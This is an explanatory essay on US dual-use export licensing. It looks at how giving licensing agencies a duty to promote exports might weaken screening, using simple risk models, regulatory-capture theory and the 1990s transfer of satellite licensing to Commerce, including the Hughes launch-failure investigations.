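# When governments stop screening dual-use technology and start promoting it

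## How governments screen dual-use exports, and how a promotion duty gets added

Dual-use technology means goods, software or know-how with both civilian and military uses. Many governments require companies to get a licence before exporting it. Sometimes the body that grants the licences, or the department above it, also has a duty to help the same companies sell abroad. How does this affect the checks, and does dangerous capability spread further as a result?

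Proliferation is the spread of a dangerous capability to states or groups that did not have it. To slow it, governments screen exports. Officials check the contents, the buyer and the intended use before allowing a sale, and monitor the goods afterwards. Countries coordinate through bodies such as the Wassenaar Arrangement, but *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (Fergusson, Kerr and Casey, 2021) explains that Wassenaar members cannot block one another's sales. Each government therefore runs its own licensing.

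The United States has two main export licensing systems. The State Department licenses military items, which it names on the Munitions List. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licenses dual-use items and some less sensitive military ones, which are listed on the Commerce Control List.

### One application, from list to delivery

Suppose a company in Oregon wants to sell forty infrared cameras to a foreign electricity company, which will use them to find overheating power lines. An army could use the same cameras to find people in the dark. This example follows the real steps for screening such a sale.

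The exporter must first work out which list covers the cameras. A wrong answer can bring criminal liability, according to the National Research Council's *Export Control Challenges Associated with Securing the Homeland* (2012). An exporter in doubt can ask the State Department, which alone can decide. If the State Department says the cameras belong to Commerce, the exporter can ask BIS for the exact entry on the Commerce Control List. The list has ten categories, including one for lasers and sensors, and each entry has a code and a reason for control, such as national security. A product not on the list can still need a licence if the buyer or the use is suspect.

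*Part 750* of the export regulations, which covers applications, gives the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) nine days to approve the application, announce that it intends to refuse, ask for more information or refer the case to other departments. Its officials look at the cameras and their stated use, the reliability of every party to the sale, and any intelligence on them. If they have doubts, they can order a pre-licence check, in which an officer establishes who the buyer is and whether its account is true. BIS judges most buyers on paper, without such a check. Its *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025 counts 54 checks, against about 30,500 applications processed in the calendar year.

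The Departments of Defense, Energy and State may review any application. Defense concentrates on national security and regional stability, Energy on nuclear items, and State on a wider range that includes crime control and sanctions. Each has 30 days to recommend approval, approval with conditions, or refusal. A department recommending refusal must cite a legal basis. If a department misses the deadline, the rules treat it as having no objection.

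These reviewers do not always see all the information BIS has. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined licensing staff and information-sharing in *Export Controls* (June 2025). GAO found that BIS kept its background reports on foreign buyers on a classified website that few people at Defense and Energy could open. Officials told the auditors that they had at times recommended refusal just to start the dispute procedure, where more information comes out.

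If Defense wants to refuse the cameras because it suspects the electricity company will pass them to the army, while State and Energy would approve, the case goes to the Operating Committee, whose chair the Secretary of Commerce selects. The chair hears the departments and decides alone. Defense has five days to appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, where officials of assistant-secretary rank decide by majority vote. Further appeals go to a cabinet-level review board and then to the President. Commerce chairs all three committees, but the other departments can outvote it on the upper two. In practice, disputes seldom go far. The National Research Council reported in 2012 that the cabinet-level board had not met in more than twenty years. The rules allow 90 days in total for all steps before the President's decision, and the average application in 2025 took 62 days.

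BIS might settle the argument by approving the sale with conditions, such as a ban on reselling the cameras. A licence covers only the goods, uses and parties named in the application. It normally lasts four years, and BIS can revoke it without notice. If BIS intends to refuse, it must give its reasons and name any changes that would make it reconsider. The exporter can appeal, sometimes on the ground of foreign availability, meaning that the buyer could get an equivalent product from another country.

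Departments with doubts about a licence often agree to it because of its conditions, so it matters whether those conditions stay in place. Defense officials gave GAO seven examples of licences from which they said BIS had removed conditions agreed in the Operating Committee. BIS acknowledged five. It said the conditions removed from three of them repeated promises the exporter had already made, and those removed from the other two covered items or uses outside the sale. That may well be right, but Defense learned of the removals only when its staff looked up old licences as precedents. BIS told GAO that it had agreed in 2023 to take such disagreements back to the other departments.

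Once the cameras arrive, an officer may visit to check that they are where they should be. A bad result can reveal diversion, which means that an export has gone to a buyer, place or use that its licence did not allow. For China and Hong Kong, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) counted 642 such checks on 9.3 million exports over five fiscal years. Most of those exports probably needed no licence, since BIS handles only some thirty thousand applications a year for the whole world, so the ratio is less worrying than it looks. The follow-up is more troubling, because BIS left 99 of the 642 cases open for months or years, and in 23 of them nobody had carried out the check at all. In 13 others the result was unsatisfactory, but staff had not put the Chinese parties on the watch list.

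BIS guidance required those steps, so this was a lapse in oversight, meaning a failure to carry out a check that the rules in force required. Deliberately relaxing a rule is not a lapse in this sense, whatever the consequences. The inspector general blamed weak supervision and tracking software that cannot send reminders, and did not cite pressure to help exporters as a cause. Screening can fail for administrative reasons, which makes it harder to attribute a failure to promotion.

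### Two departments, two legal tests

If the State Department had kept the cameras on the Munitions List, the Arms Export Control Act would have applied instead. The Act's current text requires licensing officials to consider whether an export would contribute to an arms race, help develop weapons of mass destruction, support terrorism, make conflict more likely or damage arms control agreements. Lost sales are not among these criteria, so the State Department can refuse a license on security grounds without weighing trade.

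Arms exports also face heavier procedures than dual-use exports, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Initiative* (2020). Nearly every item on the Munitions List needs a licence, and manufacturers must register and pay a yearly fee even if they export nothing. Congress gets advance notice of large sales. Yet when the National Research Council looked in 2012, the State Department was refusing only about half of one percent of applications. A strict law can shape which sales companies propose without producing many refusals.

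The Commerce Department works under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The act's policy statement, in the U.S. Code, permits controls "only after full consideration of the impact on the economy" and only as far as necessary for security or foreign policy. Officials must keep evaluating how controls affect the competitiveness of American companies and apply what they learn when imposing new controls. The statement also lists security purposes, including preventing weapons proliferation and preserving American military superiority.

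Strictly, this economic test applies when controls are made, and Congress did not write a separate test of lost sales for each licence. But the Act's licensing provisions, which sit next to *Administration of export controls* in the U.S. Code, direct Commerce to design its licensing procedure to carry out the whole policy, including trade. The one industrial test for individual applications weighs against exports, since Commerce must refuse any that would significantly harm the American defence industry.

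The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) calls security its "paramount concern" in its *BIS guiding principles*, but says it must also avoid making American companies less able to compete abroad when the country gains no "appreciable" security from it. Under that wording, any real security benefit justifies a restriction, so the dispute is over whether the benefit is real. The BIS mission statement, as reproduced by GAO, ends with "promoting continued U.S. strategic technology leadership". Pursuing leadership could mean keeping technology from rivals, or selling it so widely that other countries come to depend on American suppliers.

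### Four routes to a promotion duty

A promotion duty is a legal or political instruction to help a country's firms sell abroad. An agency that must both screen and promote exports has conflicting mandates, because doing more of one can mean doing less of the other. A screening agency can acquire a promotion duty in four main ways.

The government can transfer jurisdiction over a product from a department concerned with security to one that also promotes trade. Communications satellites moved from the State Department to the Commerce Department in 1996, and encryption followed. The Obama administration later moved many less sensitive military items to Commerce as well. Fergusson and colleagues report that between 2010 and 2018, the State Department's yearly caseload fell by 56 percent, while the caseload at Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security rose by 55 percent.

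The US government made the same transfer for most non-automatic and semi-automatic firearms in March 2020. GAO's *Export Controls* (2025), its February report on firearms, compared exports in the three fiscal years before the transfer with those in 2021 to 2023. Exports rose 7 percent, from $960 million to $1.03 billion, and the growth came from sales to resellers, particularly in countries with a high risk of diversion or misuse. This comparison cannot show that the transfer caused the rise, since demand may have changed too. In 2023 an assassin killed an Ecuadorian presidential candidate with a firearm that an American company had legally exported to Peru under a Commerce licence.

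The US Commerce Department paused many new firearms export licences in October 2023. In 2024 it adopted a presumption of denial for sales to non-government buyers in 36 countries, meaning that officials would refuse applications unless there was a strong reason to approve them. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) defended the rule on security grounds that year, then repealed it in September 2025. Its annual report describes the old policy as "ceding overseas markets to foreign firearms manufacturers" with no benefit to national security, which is the same reasoning as in the guiding principles.

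**Sometimes the office that grants licences also has to help the industry grow.** The main example is the Commerce Department's licensing of private satellites that photograph the Earth. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has come close to this position without any new statute. In 2025 it took part in negotiating AI partnerships with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates that involve exports of advanced American chips, and so helped set the terms for exports that it also screens. Its annual report lists the deals among the year's achievements. BIS says that the agreements contain strong security conditions.

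A government can leave its licensing agency's job unchanged and have another office in the same department promote the technology the agency screens. The U.S. Commerce Department has long had this conflict between screening and promotion. A 1983 Senate bill, described in a document at the Reagan Library, would have moved export licensing to a new independent agency. The Reagan administration took a smaller step in 1985, when it separated licensing from the International Trade Administration (ITA), the department's trade promotion arm. The licensing office and ITA both still answer to the Secretary of Commerce. In a recent example, Commerce promotes packages of American AI technology abroad through the American AI Exports Program, while its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls chip exports.

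The separation is incomplete in the field as well. BIS has no officers of its own covering most of Latin America and Africa, so it sometimes asks ITA's trade officers to check buyers there as a "favor". Between fiscal years 2021 and 2023, they carried out 14 checks on firearms and related items. GAO found that in 11 of these, the officer was also responsible for recruiting foreign businesses to attend an American gun trade show. Twice, the officer signed up the buyer for the show while checking it. GAO argued that a reasonable person could doubt the impartiality of such a check, but not that an officer had approved a bad buyer. Commerce agreed that the arrangement might involve conflicting duties and accepted GAO's recommendation to draw up controls.

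**Political leaders direct approvals.** A president or minister can decide that certain sales should go ahead and leave the licensing agency to process them. President Trump's decisions to let Nvidia sell AI chips to China are the leading case, and the White House also initiated the loosening of American missile export rules for armed drones. The agency's legal mandate does not change, and it keeps the same statute, formal mission and review by other departments. The mandate often stays the same when a sister office takes up promotion too, since a new sales programme there does not change the licensing rules.

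Statutes and organisation charts leave out much of what matters. Officials review many applications case by case, on their merits and with no presumption of refusal, which leaves plenty of room for an instruction from above to change the decision. An official who follows the instruction and completes every required check has committed no lapse in oversight, even if the buyer later hands the goods to an army.

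## Why a duty to promote could weaken screening

An official who must help exporters as well as screen them might approve dangerous sales that an official who only screens them would stop. The official might accept more risk for the sake of a sale, spend less time looking for risk, or start to serve the exporters instead of the public. Any of these would raise the number of approvals, so approval figures are not enough to distinguish them. But each leaves different evidence in the files and has a different remedy.

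### Accepting more risk

Suppose an official has a complete file on an export application and knows p, the chance that the goods will be diverted. The export would bring the country a benefit B, and diversion would do harm H. The buyer pays whether or not the goods are later diverted, so approval brings B and an expected harm of p × H.

Refusal does not always prevent the harm, because a rival abroad may supply the buyer instead. If s is the chance of that, approval adds only p × (1 − s) × H to the harm that would have occurred anyway. Finally, let w be the weight the official puts on the benefit. At w = 1, a unit of benefit counts the same as a unit of harm, and at w = 3 it counts three times as much. The official approves when the weighted benefit is larger than the added harm, which means when p is below

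p* = wB / ((1 − s)H)

Suppose the benefit is 1, the harm is 20 and no rival could supply the buyer. An official who gives the benefit a weight of w = 1 approves any export with a risk below 5%. If a duty to promote raises w to 3, the limit rises to 15%. The official then approves an export with a 10% risk that they would previously have refused, even though its expected harm is 2 and its benefit is 1.

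Both limits also rise if a rival supplier might fill the order. They double if the chance of that is 50% (s = 0.5).

| Chance that a rival would supply the buyer | Risk limit at w = 1 | Risk limit at w = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 15% |
| 50% | 10% | 30% |
| 90% | 50% | No limit |

In the bottom right corner the formula gives 150%, so the official would approve the export even if diversion were certain. The result therefore depends heavily on who estimates s. Exporters who appeal a refusal on the ground of foreign availability benefit from a high estimate, and an official who also has to promote exports has a reason to believe them. The limit can therefore rise even if no one has decided that sales matter more.

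A higher limit is not always a mistake. How much weight to give exports is a political choice, and an official who gave them none would refuse anything that carried any risk.

The amount of extra proliferation depends on how many applications have a diversion risk between the old limit and the new one. If an office handles 30,000 applications a year and 300 of them have a risk of about 10%, raising the limit from 5% to 15% would lead to about 30 more diversions a year. If only ten applications have that risk, it would lead to about one more.

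An investigator could test whether a duty to promote had changed how officials weigh security against exports by comparing pairs of similar applications from before and after the duty took effect. It would be evidence of a change if officials recorded the same risk and spent the same time on both applications, but refused the earlier one and approved the later one. A rise in overruled objections from the Defense Department would also be evidence. The investigator would have to rule out other causes, such as a new foreign supplier, which would lead even an official who cared only about security to accept more risk.

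### Looking less closely

The formula assumes p is known. In practice, someone has to find it out, which takes hours they could spend on something else.

The economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modelled what happens when an employer rewards only one part of a job. Their opening example is a dispute over paying teachers by their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Critics replied that teachers would spend more time on the basic skills in the tests and less on curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the tests did not measure. In the model, a worker divides limited attention between tasks, and the employer sees only an imperfect measure of how well each is done. Paying more for one task then draws attention away from the others.

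They also derive how large the reward should be. Suppose a licensing office can measure its help to exporters but not the quality of its screening. Let m be the value of one more unit of effort on promotion, u the value of one more unit of effort on screening, and k the screening effort lost for each extra unit of effort on promotion. The best reward for promotion is then proportional to m − ku. If extra screening is worth twice as much as extra promotion, and each extra hour of promotion takes half an hour away from screening, the office should offer no reward for sales, even if it can measure them perfectly.

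Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that a fixed wage with no bonus is best when the two tasks compete fully for the same hours and the unmeasured one is essential. They use this to explain why homeowners seldom offer builders a bonus for finishing on time, since a builder would earn it by neglecting details that the owner cannot easily measure.

The law professor Biber (2009), in *Too Many Things to Do*, extended the theory to public agencies, where staff such as licensing officers earn fixed salaries and rewards take other forms. Congress can call agency heads to unpleasant hearings or change their agencies' budgets and powers, and the President can remove political appointees. Biber concedes that these tools are much cruder than pay in a private company. Because Congress and the President can reward only what they can see, he expects agencies to neglect goals that are hard to measure and conflict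 with goals that are easy to measure. He stresses that this can happen even in an agency that no industry has captured and that sincerely shares the aims Congress gave it.

An export licensing department can count contracts, dollars and days per application by the end of the quarter, but it can't count the diversions it prevented, because nobody can know what a refused buyer would have done with the goods.

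Biber's main case is the U.S. Forest Service, which Congress told in 1960 to manage the national forests for recreation, grazing, water and wildlife as well as timber. Managers could count timber, and they judged field staff by whether they met timber quotas. The Service was slow to gather information about its other goals and stayed focused on timber for years. Biber also names other causes for this focus. Most of the staff had trained as foresters, a profession that then centred on timber, part of the budget came from timber sales, and members of Congress from logging districts kept asking for more timber. The case therefore cannot show how much the Service favoured timber because it was easier to count.

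He also considers whether Congress minded. If its committees kept asking for timber, the Service may have been doing what Congress wanted. Likewise, if legislators complain about slow export licences and seldom ask about diversion, a licensing office that hurries may be doing what they want.

An invented example shows how hurrying could let more dangerous exports through without anyone choosing to accept more risk. Suppose 5% of applications would end in diversion if the officer approved them, and the officer has 40 hours. At one hour each, the officer gets through 40 applications, of which two are bad. A one-hour check catches 30% of the bad ones, so on average the officer refuses 0.6 and approves 39.4, of which 1.4 are bad. At four hours each, the officer gets through only ten applications, of which half of one, on average, is bad. The longer check catches 80%, so the officer approves 9.6,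 of which 0.1 are bad. (The officer in this example never refuses a harmless export.)

If the department judges the officer by approvals, the quick method looks four times as productive. It also lets through fourteen times as many bad exports. Part of the increase comes from handling more applications, but the share of bad approvals also rises, from about 1% to 3.6%.

Whether the quick method is worse depends on how much harm a diversion does. With the values used earlier, a benefit of 1 per approval and a harm of 20 per diversion, the quick method has a net benefit of 39.4 − 28 = 11.4, compared with 9.6 − 2 = 7.6 for the slow one. The slow method becomes better once the harm per diversion exceeds about 23. At 50, the quick method has a net loss of 30.6, while the slow one still has a net benefit of 4.6. Quick checks may therefore be sensible for ordinary electronics and reckless for equipment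 that could help someone build a nuclear weapon.

More staff would remove most of the problem. Four officers could give all 40 applications four hours each, and they would approve 38.4, of which 0.4 would be bad. A department that takes on a promotion duty can screen as well as before if it hires enough people.

Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest instead putting the tasks that are easy to measure in one person's job and the rest in another's. Biber doubts that governments can often split an agency this way, because its goals may be too entangled. He discusses having a second agency comment on decisions or block them. In dual-use licensing, other departments already have a role between these two, since they review applications and can appeal decisions, but they do not always see everything BIS knows about a buyer.

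Diverted effort would show up in timesheets and staffing records, as officers moved to sales work and spent fewer hours on each application. They would also make fewer checks on buyers for the same number of applications. If an export then went astray, its file would contain a risk that nobody had noticed, whereas after a change in weighting it would contain one that somebody had noted and accepted.

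Ordinary understaffing also produces thin screening files, so an investigator would also have to show that the hours lost from screening went to promotion. The trade officers who checked firearms buyers while recruiting for a gun show are a good case to examine, because they did both jobs.

### Serving the exporters

A regulator is captured when it drifts towards serving the industry it regulates instead of its official purpose. Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that capture is the norm, describing regulation as "acquired by the industry".

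Stigler's explanation is that an industry gains a great deal from a favourable rule and can offer a political party votes and money in return. The rule costs everyone else more in total, but the cost is spread over millions of people, few of whom have much reason to learn about it. By his figures, quotas on imported oil cost Americans at least $5 billion a year. A politician who opposed them would have gained little and made a determined enemy of the oil industry.

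Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking freight from the railways. Limits tended to be looser where farmers owned more trucks and stricter where rail journeys were short, which is where trucks competed hardest.

Export licensing looks vulnerable on this account. A few large companies gain from each loosened rule, and the people harmed by diverted goods may live abroad and have no vote in the exporting country. But most of Stigler's examples are industries that want regulation, such as rules that keep out new competitors, whereas exporters usually want less regulation.

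Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, call the exporters' kind of capture "corrosive", meaning that firms get a regulator to weaken its rules or enforcement. They also think that commentators diagnose capture far too readily. An industry's benefit from a rule may be a reason to suspect capture, but it does not prove that the industry improperly influenced the rule.

Carpenter and Moss therefore set three conditions for claiming capture. The claim must rest on an account of the public interest that critics could show to be wrong. Policy must have moved away from that interest and towards the industry's. The industry must also have deliberately sought this shift, and its efforts must plausibly have caused an appreciable part of it. Carpenter and Moss admit that their standard may miss some real cases.

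The approval formula could define the public interest. If an office begins to approve exports whose risk is above the limit at w = 1, its policy has moved away from that standard, though critics can dispute the values of B, H and s. Industry's role is harder to establish. An agency that approves more sales because a president told it to is following instructions and has not drifted. This could still be capture if exporters had obtained the instruction against the public interest, since Carpenter and Moss accept that an industry can work through elected politicians as well as through an agency.

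BIS gave lost sales as a reason for repealing its firearms rule in 2025. To call the repeal regulatory capture, a critic would also need evidence that gunmakers tried to influence the decision, such as letters, meetings, donations or job offers, and some reason to think they succeeded.

Officials who deal with an industry every day may also take on its assumptions without noticing, which the legal scholar James Kwak calls cultural capture. Carpenter and Moss demand the same proof for this as for any other kind of capture. They also describe weak capture, in which the public still does better with the regulation than without it. A weakly captured licensing office might therefore continue to stop the worst exports.

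Outsiders can seldom get this sort of proof about export licences, because governments keep the applications secret. Wagner (2021), in *Whose Politics?*, describes the problem mainly in the European Union. Exporters make claims about human rights in the buyer's country that no expert on the subject systematically audits. Licensing officials repeatedly told Wagner that they did not feel competent to judge these claims, and commercial deadlines left them little time to try. The public learned about the use of surveillance technology in Syria, Libya and Bahrain from journalists, researchers and campaigners rather than from the licensing authorities.

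Wagner uses the word "capture" in his subtitle, but he does not trace any company's efforts to influence a decision. Officials who lack time and expertise would make the same mistakes without pressure from exporters, so his evidence fits hurried screening at least as well as capture. Outsiders cannot tell which it was while the files stay closed. Wagner proposes publishing all applications, approved or refused, without the exporter's identity or the exact product name, and having human rights bodies audit a sample.

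### The case for giving one department both jobs

Every licensing decision weighs a sale against a risk, even when another office handles promotion. Separating the two duties may leave the decision with officials who see only one side. An official responsible only for security is blamed when an export is diverted but does not answer for contracts lost by refusing harmless exports, and so will tend to refuse too much. A department with both duties has to answer for both kinds of mistake. This corrects the bias only if the department can see both kinds about equally well, and Biber's theory gives reasons to doubt that it can.

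A department close to industry should also understand the technology better, because its officials learn from companies what a product can do, who normally buys it and which orders look odd. Companies may be more open with an office that helps them. Promotion and screening would then be what economists call complements, tasks that make each other easier, so rewarding one would improve the other.

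In the 40-hour example, familiarity with the products might let the officer catch 60% of bad applications in a one-hour check instead of 30%. The officer would then approve 38.8 applications at the same speed, and 0.8 of them would be bad instead of 1.4. But the companies that supply this knowledge have a stake in the officer's decisions, and Carpenter and Moss's book lists expertise and information among the ways industries influence regulators. Officials can also learn about products without a duty to promote them.

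Over-control can also help competitors. If a government refuses a sale, the order may go to a foreign company, which can spend the profit on improving its product. The product then becomes a closer substitute, which raises s, so the next refusal prevents less harm. This reasoning has shaped American policy since the 1980s, according to a Phenomenal World review of *Knowledge Regulation and National Security in Postwar America* (2022), a history of export controls by Mario Daniels and John Krige. Officials came to see world market share in products such as memory chips as a source of security, because the profits would pay for research that would also benefit the armed forces.

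Sometimes the companies themselves move. Wagner quotes an Israeli seller of surveillance technology who said competitors set up in countries with weak regulation and divided research, sales and deployment among separate firms so that nobody could trace them. Wagner calls such countries "export control havens", but acknowledges that the seller may have wanted an advantage over those competitors. He wants more countries to join the Wassenaar Arrangement and governments to blacklist the havens, and does not conclude that Europe should loosen its own rules. His proposals assume that governments can reduce s, while the argument for exporting more takes it as given. Refusal can also be worthwhile when a rival will eventually catch up. If the rival needs five years, the refusing government gains that time.

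Selling can also give a government influence over the buyer. A buyer of complex equipment may need spare parts, repairs and software updates for years, and the exporting government can attach conditions, send officers to inspect and threaten to stop supplies. If the buyer goes to a rival, the government has none of this influence, and diversion may do more harm. Suppose a diverted export does 20 units of harm under a licence but 30 if it comes from a rival, and there is a 70% chance that the rival would sell. For each buyer who diverts, refusal then leads to 21 units of harm on average and approval to 20, so approval is slightly safer even without counting the income from the sale.

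The Reagan administration tried to use trade in this way, offering China more high-technology trade in return for halting the spread of Chinese missiles in the Middle East, according to the Phenomenal World review. In 1983 the Commerce Department moved China into its most liberal control category, alongside Western Europe and Japan. The value of approved licences for China rose from under $375 million in 1980 to $5.5 billion in 1985. The offer shows that officials believed trade could give them influence, and the licence figures show how much they were willing to sell, but neither is evidence that the approach worked.

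A threat to stop supplies works only if the buyer believes it. A department that takes credit for each sale will find the threat hard to carry out, and companies that rely on the buyer's orders will lobby against it. A government that wants influence from its exports therefore needs licensing officials who are free to refuse further sales.

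## Communications satellites moved from the State Department to the Commerce Department

In the late 1990s American companies supplied about two-thirds of the world's satellites, by the industry's own figures, but American rockets made only about 40 percent of the launches. The shortage of rockets dated from 1986, when the space shuttle Challenger exploded. Washington had required companies to launch commercial satellites on the shuttle, and the main European alternative also exploded within months. China was offering launches for much less, and in 1988 President Reagan agreed to let Chinese rockets carry American satellites. In return, China gave assurances that it would stop selling intermediate-range missiles in the Middle East (Lamb 2005, *Satellites, Security, and Scandal*).

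Sending a satellite to a Chinese launch site counts as an export, even if the customer is in Australia. Until 1992 the exporter needed a State Department licence, because communications satellites were on the Munitions List.

### How control moved, 1992 to 1996

In November 1990 President George H. W. Bush ordered the State Department to take dual-use items off the Munitions List unless this would put significant security interests at risk. No other country controlled communications satellites as munitions. Officials from several departments then identified nine features that made a commercial satellite militarily sensitive. One was an antenna that can focus on a spot no more than about 200 nautical miles across, because it can serve as a listening device. Others were resistance to jamming, encryption devices and motors that can restart in orbit to move the satellite over new areas. In October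 1992 the State Department issued rules giving Commerce the satellites that had none of these features, about half of those on the list, according to Lamb. The Clinton administration approved the change in July 1993.

In August 1993 the United States imposed sanctions on China for passing missile equipment to Pakistan. The sanctions blocked satellites that needed a State Department licence but not those licensed by Commerce. Hughes, a large satellite maker, had a State Department licence to send the Apstar 2 satellite to China for launch. It substituted a model that fell under Commerce, which licensed it in February 1994.

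Satellite makers also pressed for the rest of the list to move. In September 1993 the Trade Promotion Coordinating Committee, an interagency body, committed the administration to a review that would speed the transfer. In April 1995 C. Michael Armstrong, who ran Hughes and chaired the President's Export Council, a trade advisory body, took the matter up with Secretary of State Warren Christopher.

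Christopher had a technical group examine the question. In autumn 1995 he followed its advice, refusing to give up the remaining satellites and agreeing only to shorten the list of sensitive features. (GAO dates the refusal to October, a State Department witness to September.) The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies supported him. Commerce appealed to the National Security Council and the President. In March 1996 President Clinton announced that all commercial communications satellites would go to Commerce, and the regulations took effect that autumn.

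By then the State and Defense Departments had changed sides. Their officials explained why in June 1998, in hearings published as the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *The Adequacy of Commerce Department Satellite Export Controls* (1999). Commerce had accepted several safeguards:

- An order of December 1995 opened its licence applications to the State, Defense and Energy Departments and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. Commerce had previously referred about 52 percent of applications to other agencies, and afterwards it referred more than 90 percent.
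- For satellites, the five agencies would decide disputed applications by majority vote, instead of leaving the first decision to a Commerce chair.
- Officials could refuse a satellite to any destination on broad security or foreign policy grounds, and makers could not use the formal procedure for claiming foreign availability. In the approval formula, that claim is what raises the acceptable risk most steeply.
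- Every launch needed Defense Department monitors, at the company's expense.

Exporters clearly sought this transfer, which meets one of Carpenter and Moss's conditions for claiming capture. It is harder to show that the policy moved away from the public interest, because the departments responsible for security eventually endorsed it. But their endorsement is weaker evidence than it seems, because they gave it after the President's staff had reopened the question, and the officials who defended it in 1998 still worked for him.

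### What differed under Commerce

GAO compared the two systems in Senate testimony in September 1998. It had raised many of the same points before, and William Reinsch, the Commerce official in charge of export licensing, had answered them at the June hearing.

The largest difference between the two systems was who decided. Commerce had no part in the State Department's system, and officials said State routinely deferred to Defense on security objections. After 1996, Defense had to persuade a majority of the agencies or take its objection to cabinet level, and no objection had gone that far in recent years. Reinsch replied that any agency could hold up a licence until the President ruled on it, and that the agencies had agreed on every satellite application.

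The head of the Defense office that reviewed licences told the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs that he had overruled his own analysts "plenty of times", sometimes because a case was not important enough to take to his superiors. He was speaking of licences in general, and said no satellite case had reached a vote. Even so, his account shows how an agency can agree to a licence against its analysts' advice, and leave its right of appeal unused, because an appeal would take up a senior official's time.

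Sanctions for selling missile components, as opposed to whole missiles, could also stop exports of satellites licensed by State but not those licensed by Commerce. Reinsch defended this as what Congress had intended for the lesser offence. Congress lost its advance notice of individual satellite exports, although this made little difference for China. Since the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings, a satellite could go there only if the President waived sanctions, and he had to notify Congress of each waiver. By the time of the hearing, Congress had received 20 such notices and blocked none of the exports.

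GAO also found Commerce's control of technical information less clear than the State Department's. A company needed no licence to market a satellite, and Commerce had told one large maker that some of its technical data needed no individual licence. Reinsch said that Commerce's conditions on technology were almost identical to the State Department's.

GAO concluded that Commerce's system gives more weight to commercial interests by design, "implicitly accepting greater security risks". The State Department's system reduces the risk without removing it. GAO based this conclusion on the laws and procedures, and did not compare how much technology had leaked under each system. It called the choice of department "a difficult judgment". Neither department had ever refused a licence for a satellite launch, so protection depended on the conditions attached to each licence and on whether anyone enforced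 them.

### Why explaining a crash can help a missile programme

Launching a satellite on a Chinese rocket need not reveal much. American guards accompany the sealed satellite to the launch site, and the Chinese engineers learn only what they need to attach it. A failed launch increases the risk, because both sides want to know what went wrong. The US Air Force handbook for launch monitors, quoted in the 1999 report of a House Select Committee chaired by Christopher Cox (the Cox Committee), warns that technology transfer is most likely after an accident.

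After a rocket crashes, investigators compare the measurements it radioed back with a mathematical model of how it should have flown. They list the faults that could explain the difference and test each one. If an outside engineer points out that the model leaves out a force, or that the favoured explanation does not fit the data, the rocket's builders learn what to fix without receiving any parts or blueprints. They may also learn a better way to look for faults.

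The same lesson can apply to missiles. China's Long March rockets descend from its ballistic missiles, and the CSS-4, which could reach the United States, also served as the booster for several Long March models. *China*, a report for Congress (Kan 2001), reproduces a CIA comparison of 11 kinds of technology in satellite rockets and intercontinental missiles. Six are the same in both, including engines and propellants, four are similar, including guidance, and only the warhead is unique to missiles.

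Greater reliability would matter to a small force. The Cox Committee counted about 20 Chinese CSS-4 missiles. If a quarter of them failed in flight (a hypothetical figure), 15 would work. Halving the failure rate would raise the number to 17.5, a bigger gain than building three more missiles with the old failure rate.

How much China's missiles benefit depends on what the engineers fix. John Pike of the Federation of American Scientists pointed out that Long March rockets are longer than the CSS-4, bend more in flight and carry larger nose cones, so some of their problems do not arise on the missile. Henry Sokolski, a former Defense official, countered that the most valuable help was intangible, such as methods of analysing stress and assuring quality, and would carry over to missiles.

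### Hughes and the crash of 1995

The State Department also had a difficult case before any satellite moved to Commerce. In December 1992 a Long March rocket exploded while carrying Optus B2, a Hughes satellite built for an Australian customer. The State Department's licence forbade Hughes to give any help that might improve Chinese rockets, and Defense monitors attended Hughes's meetings with Chinese officials during the investigation. Hughes nevertheless told the Chinese how to improve the fairing, the nose cone that shields the satellite during launch. Hughes says a Defense monitor approved each disclosure. The monitor doubts this, and the surviving records only partly support Hughes. The Select Committee found that the monitor had no authority to widen the licence anyway. The State Department never charged Hughes over Optus B2, citing the passage of time and conflicting memories.

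On 26 January 1995 another rocket of the same model exploded while carrying the Apstar 2 satellite. The satellite had only a Commerce Department licence. Defense monitored launches only when there was a State Department licence, because it had assumed that every launch would need at least one, so it sent no monitor. Hughes concluded that the wind had broken the fairing, and it wanted the Chinese to accept this and repair the design so that insurers would cover later launches.

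In March 1995 Commerce officials told Hughes that the State Department controlled any data that could improve the rocket. In late April the company showed its analysis to the Commerce licensing officer handling the export, and he allowed Hughes to share the findings. That summer he cleared the final report, which recommended changes to the fairing. He did not consult the State or Defense Department. He later said he had thought the fairing was part of the satellite, and acknowledged the mistake. According to the Select Committee, the Hughes officials responsible knew that the State Department controlled such information.

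In June 1998 Reinsch was still telling senators that Hughes had done its analysis without Chinese participation, and that its report contained only information already covered by the original licence. Commerce gave Defense the documents in July. In December Defense reported that Hughes and the Chinese had worked closely on a joint investigation from February to August 1995, with meetings in China. Hughes had shown Chinese engineers how to correct their models of the loads on a rocket in flight, including the forces on the fairing. Defense judged that this could contribute to China's missile capabilities but had probably not altered the strategic balance. Lamb reports a Hughes claim that a Defense monitor had also cleared these exchanges, but the head of the monitoring agency testified that the agency had monitored neither the launch nor the investigation.

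The rules required a State Department licence for this kind of help, so Commerce's approval was a lapse in oversight. Nothing in the record suggests that the officer knowingly put a sale ahead of a security risk. He failed to see the risk, perhaps because he checked hurriedly or made an ordinary error about a rocket part. But the 1992 transfer made the error possible. It divided authority between two departments at the point where the satellite meets the rocket, and Hughes took its question to the department that had licensed the satellite.

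Lockheed Martin also got into trouble because licensing was divided between the two departments. A company it later acquired had a Commerce licence when it assessed a Chinese motor for another satellite in 1994. In 2000 the State Department charged Lockheed Martin with giving unlicensed help that could benefit missiles. Lockheed Martin denied breaking the law but agreed to a $13 million settlement.

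### Loral and the crash of 1996

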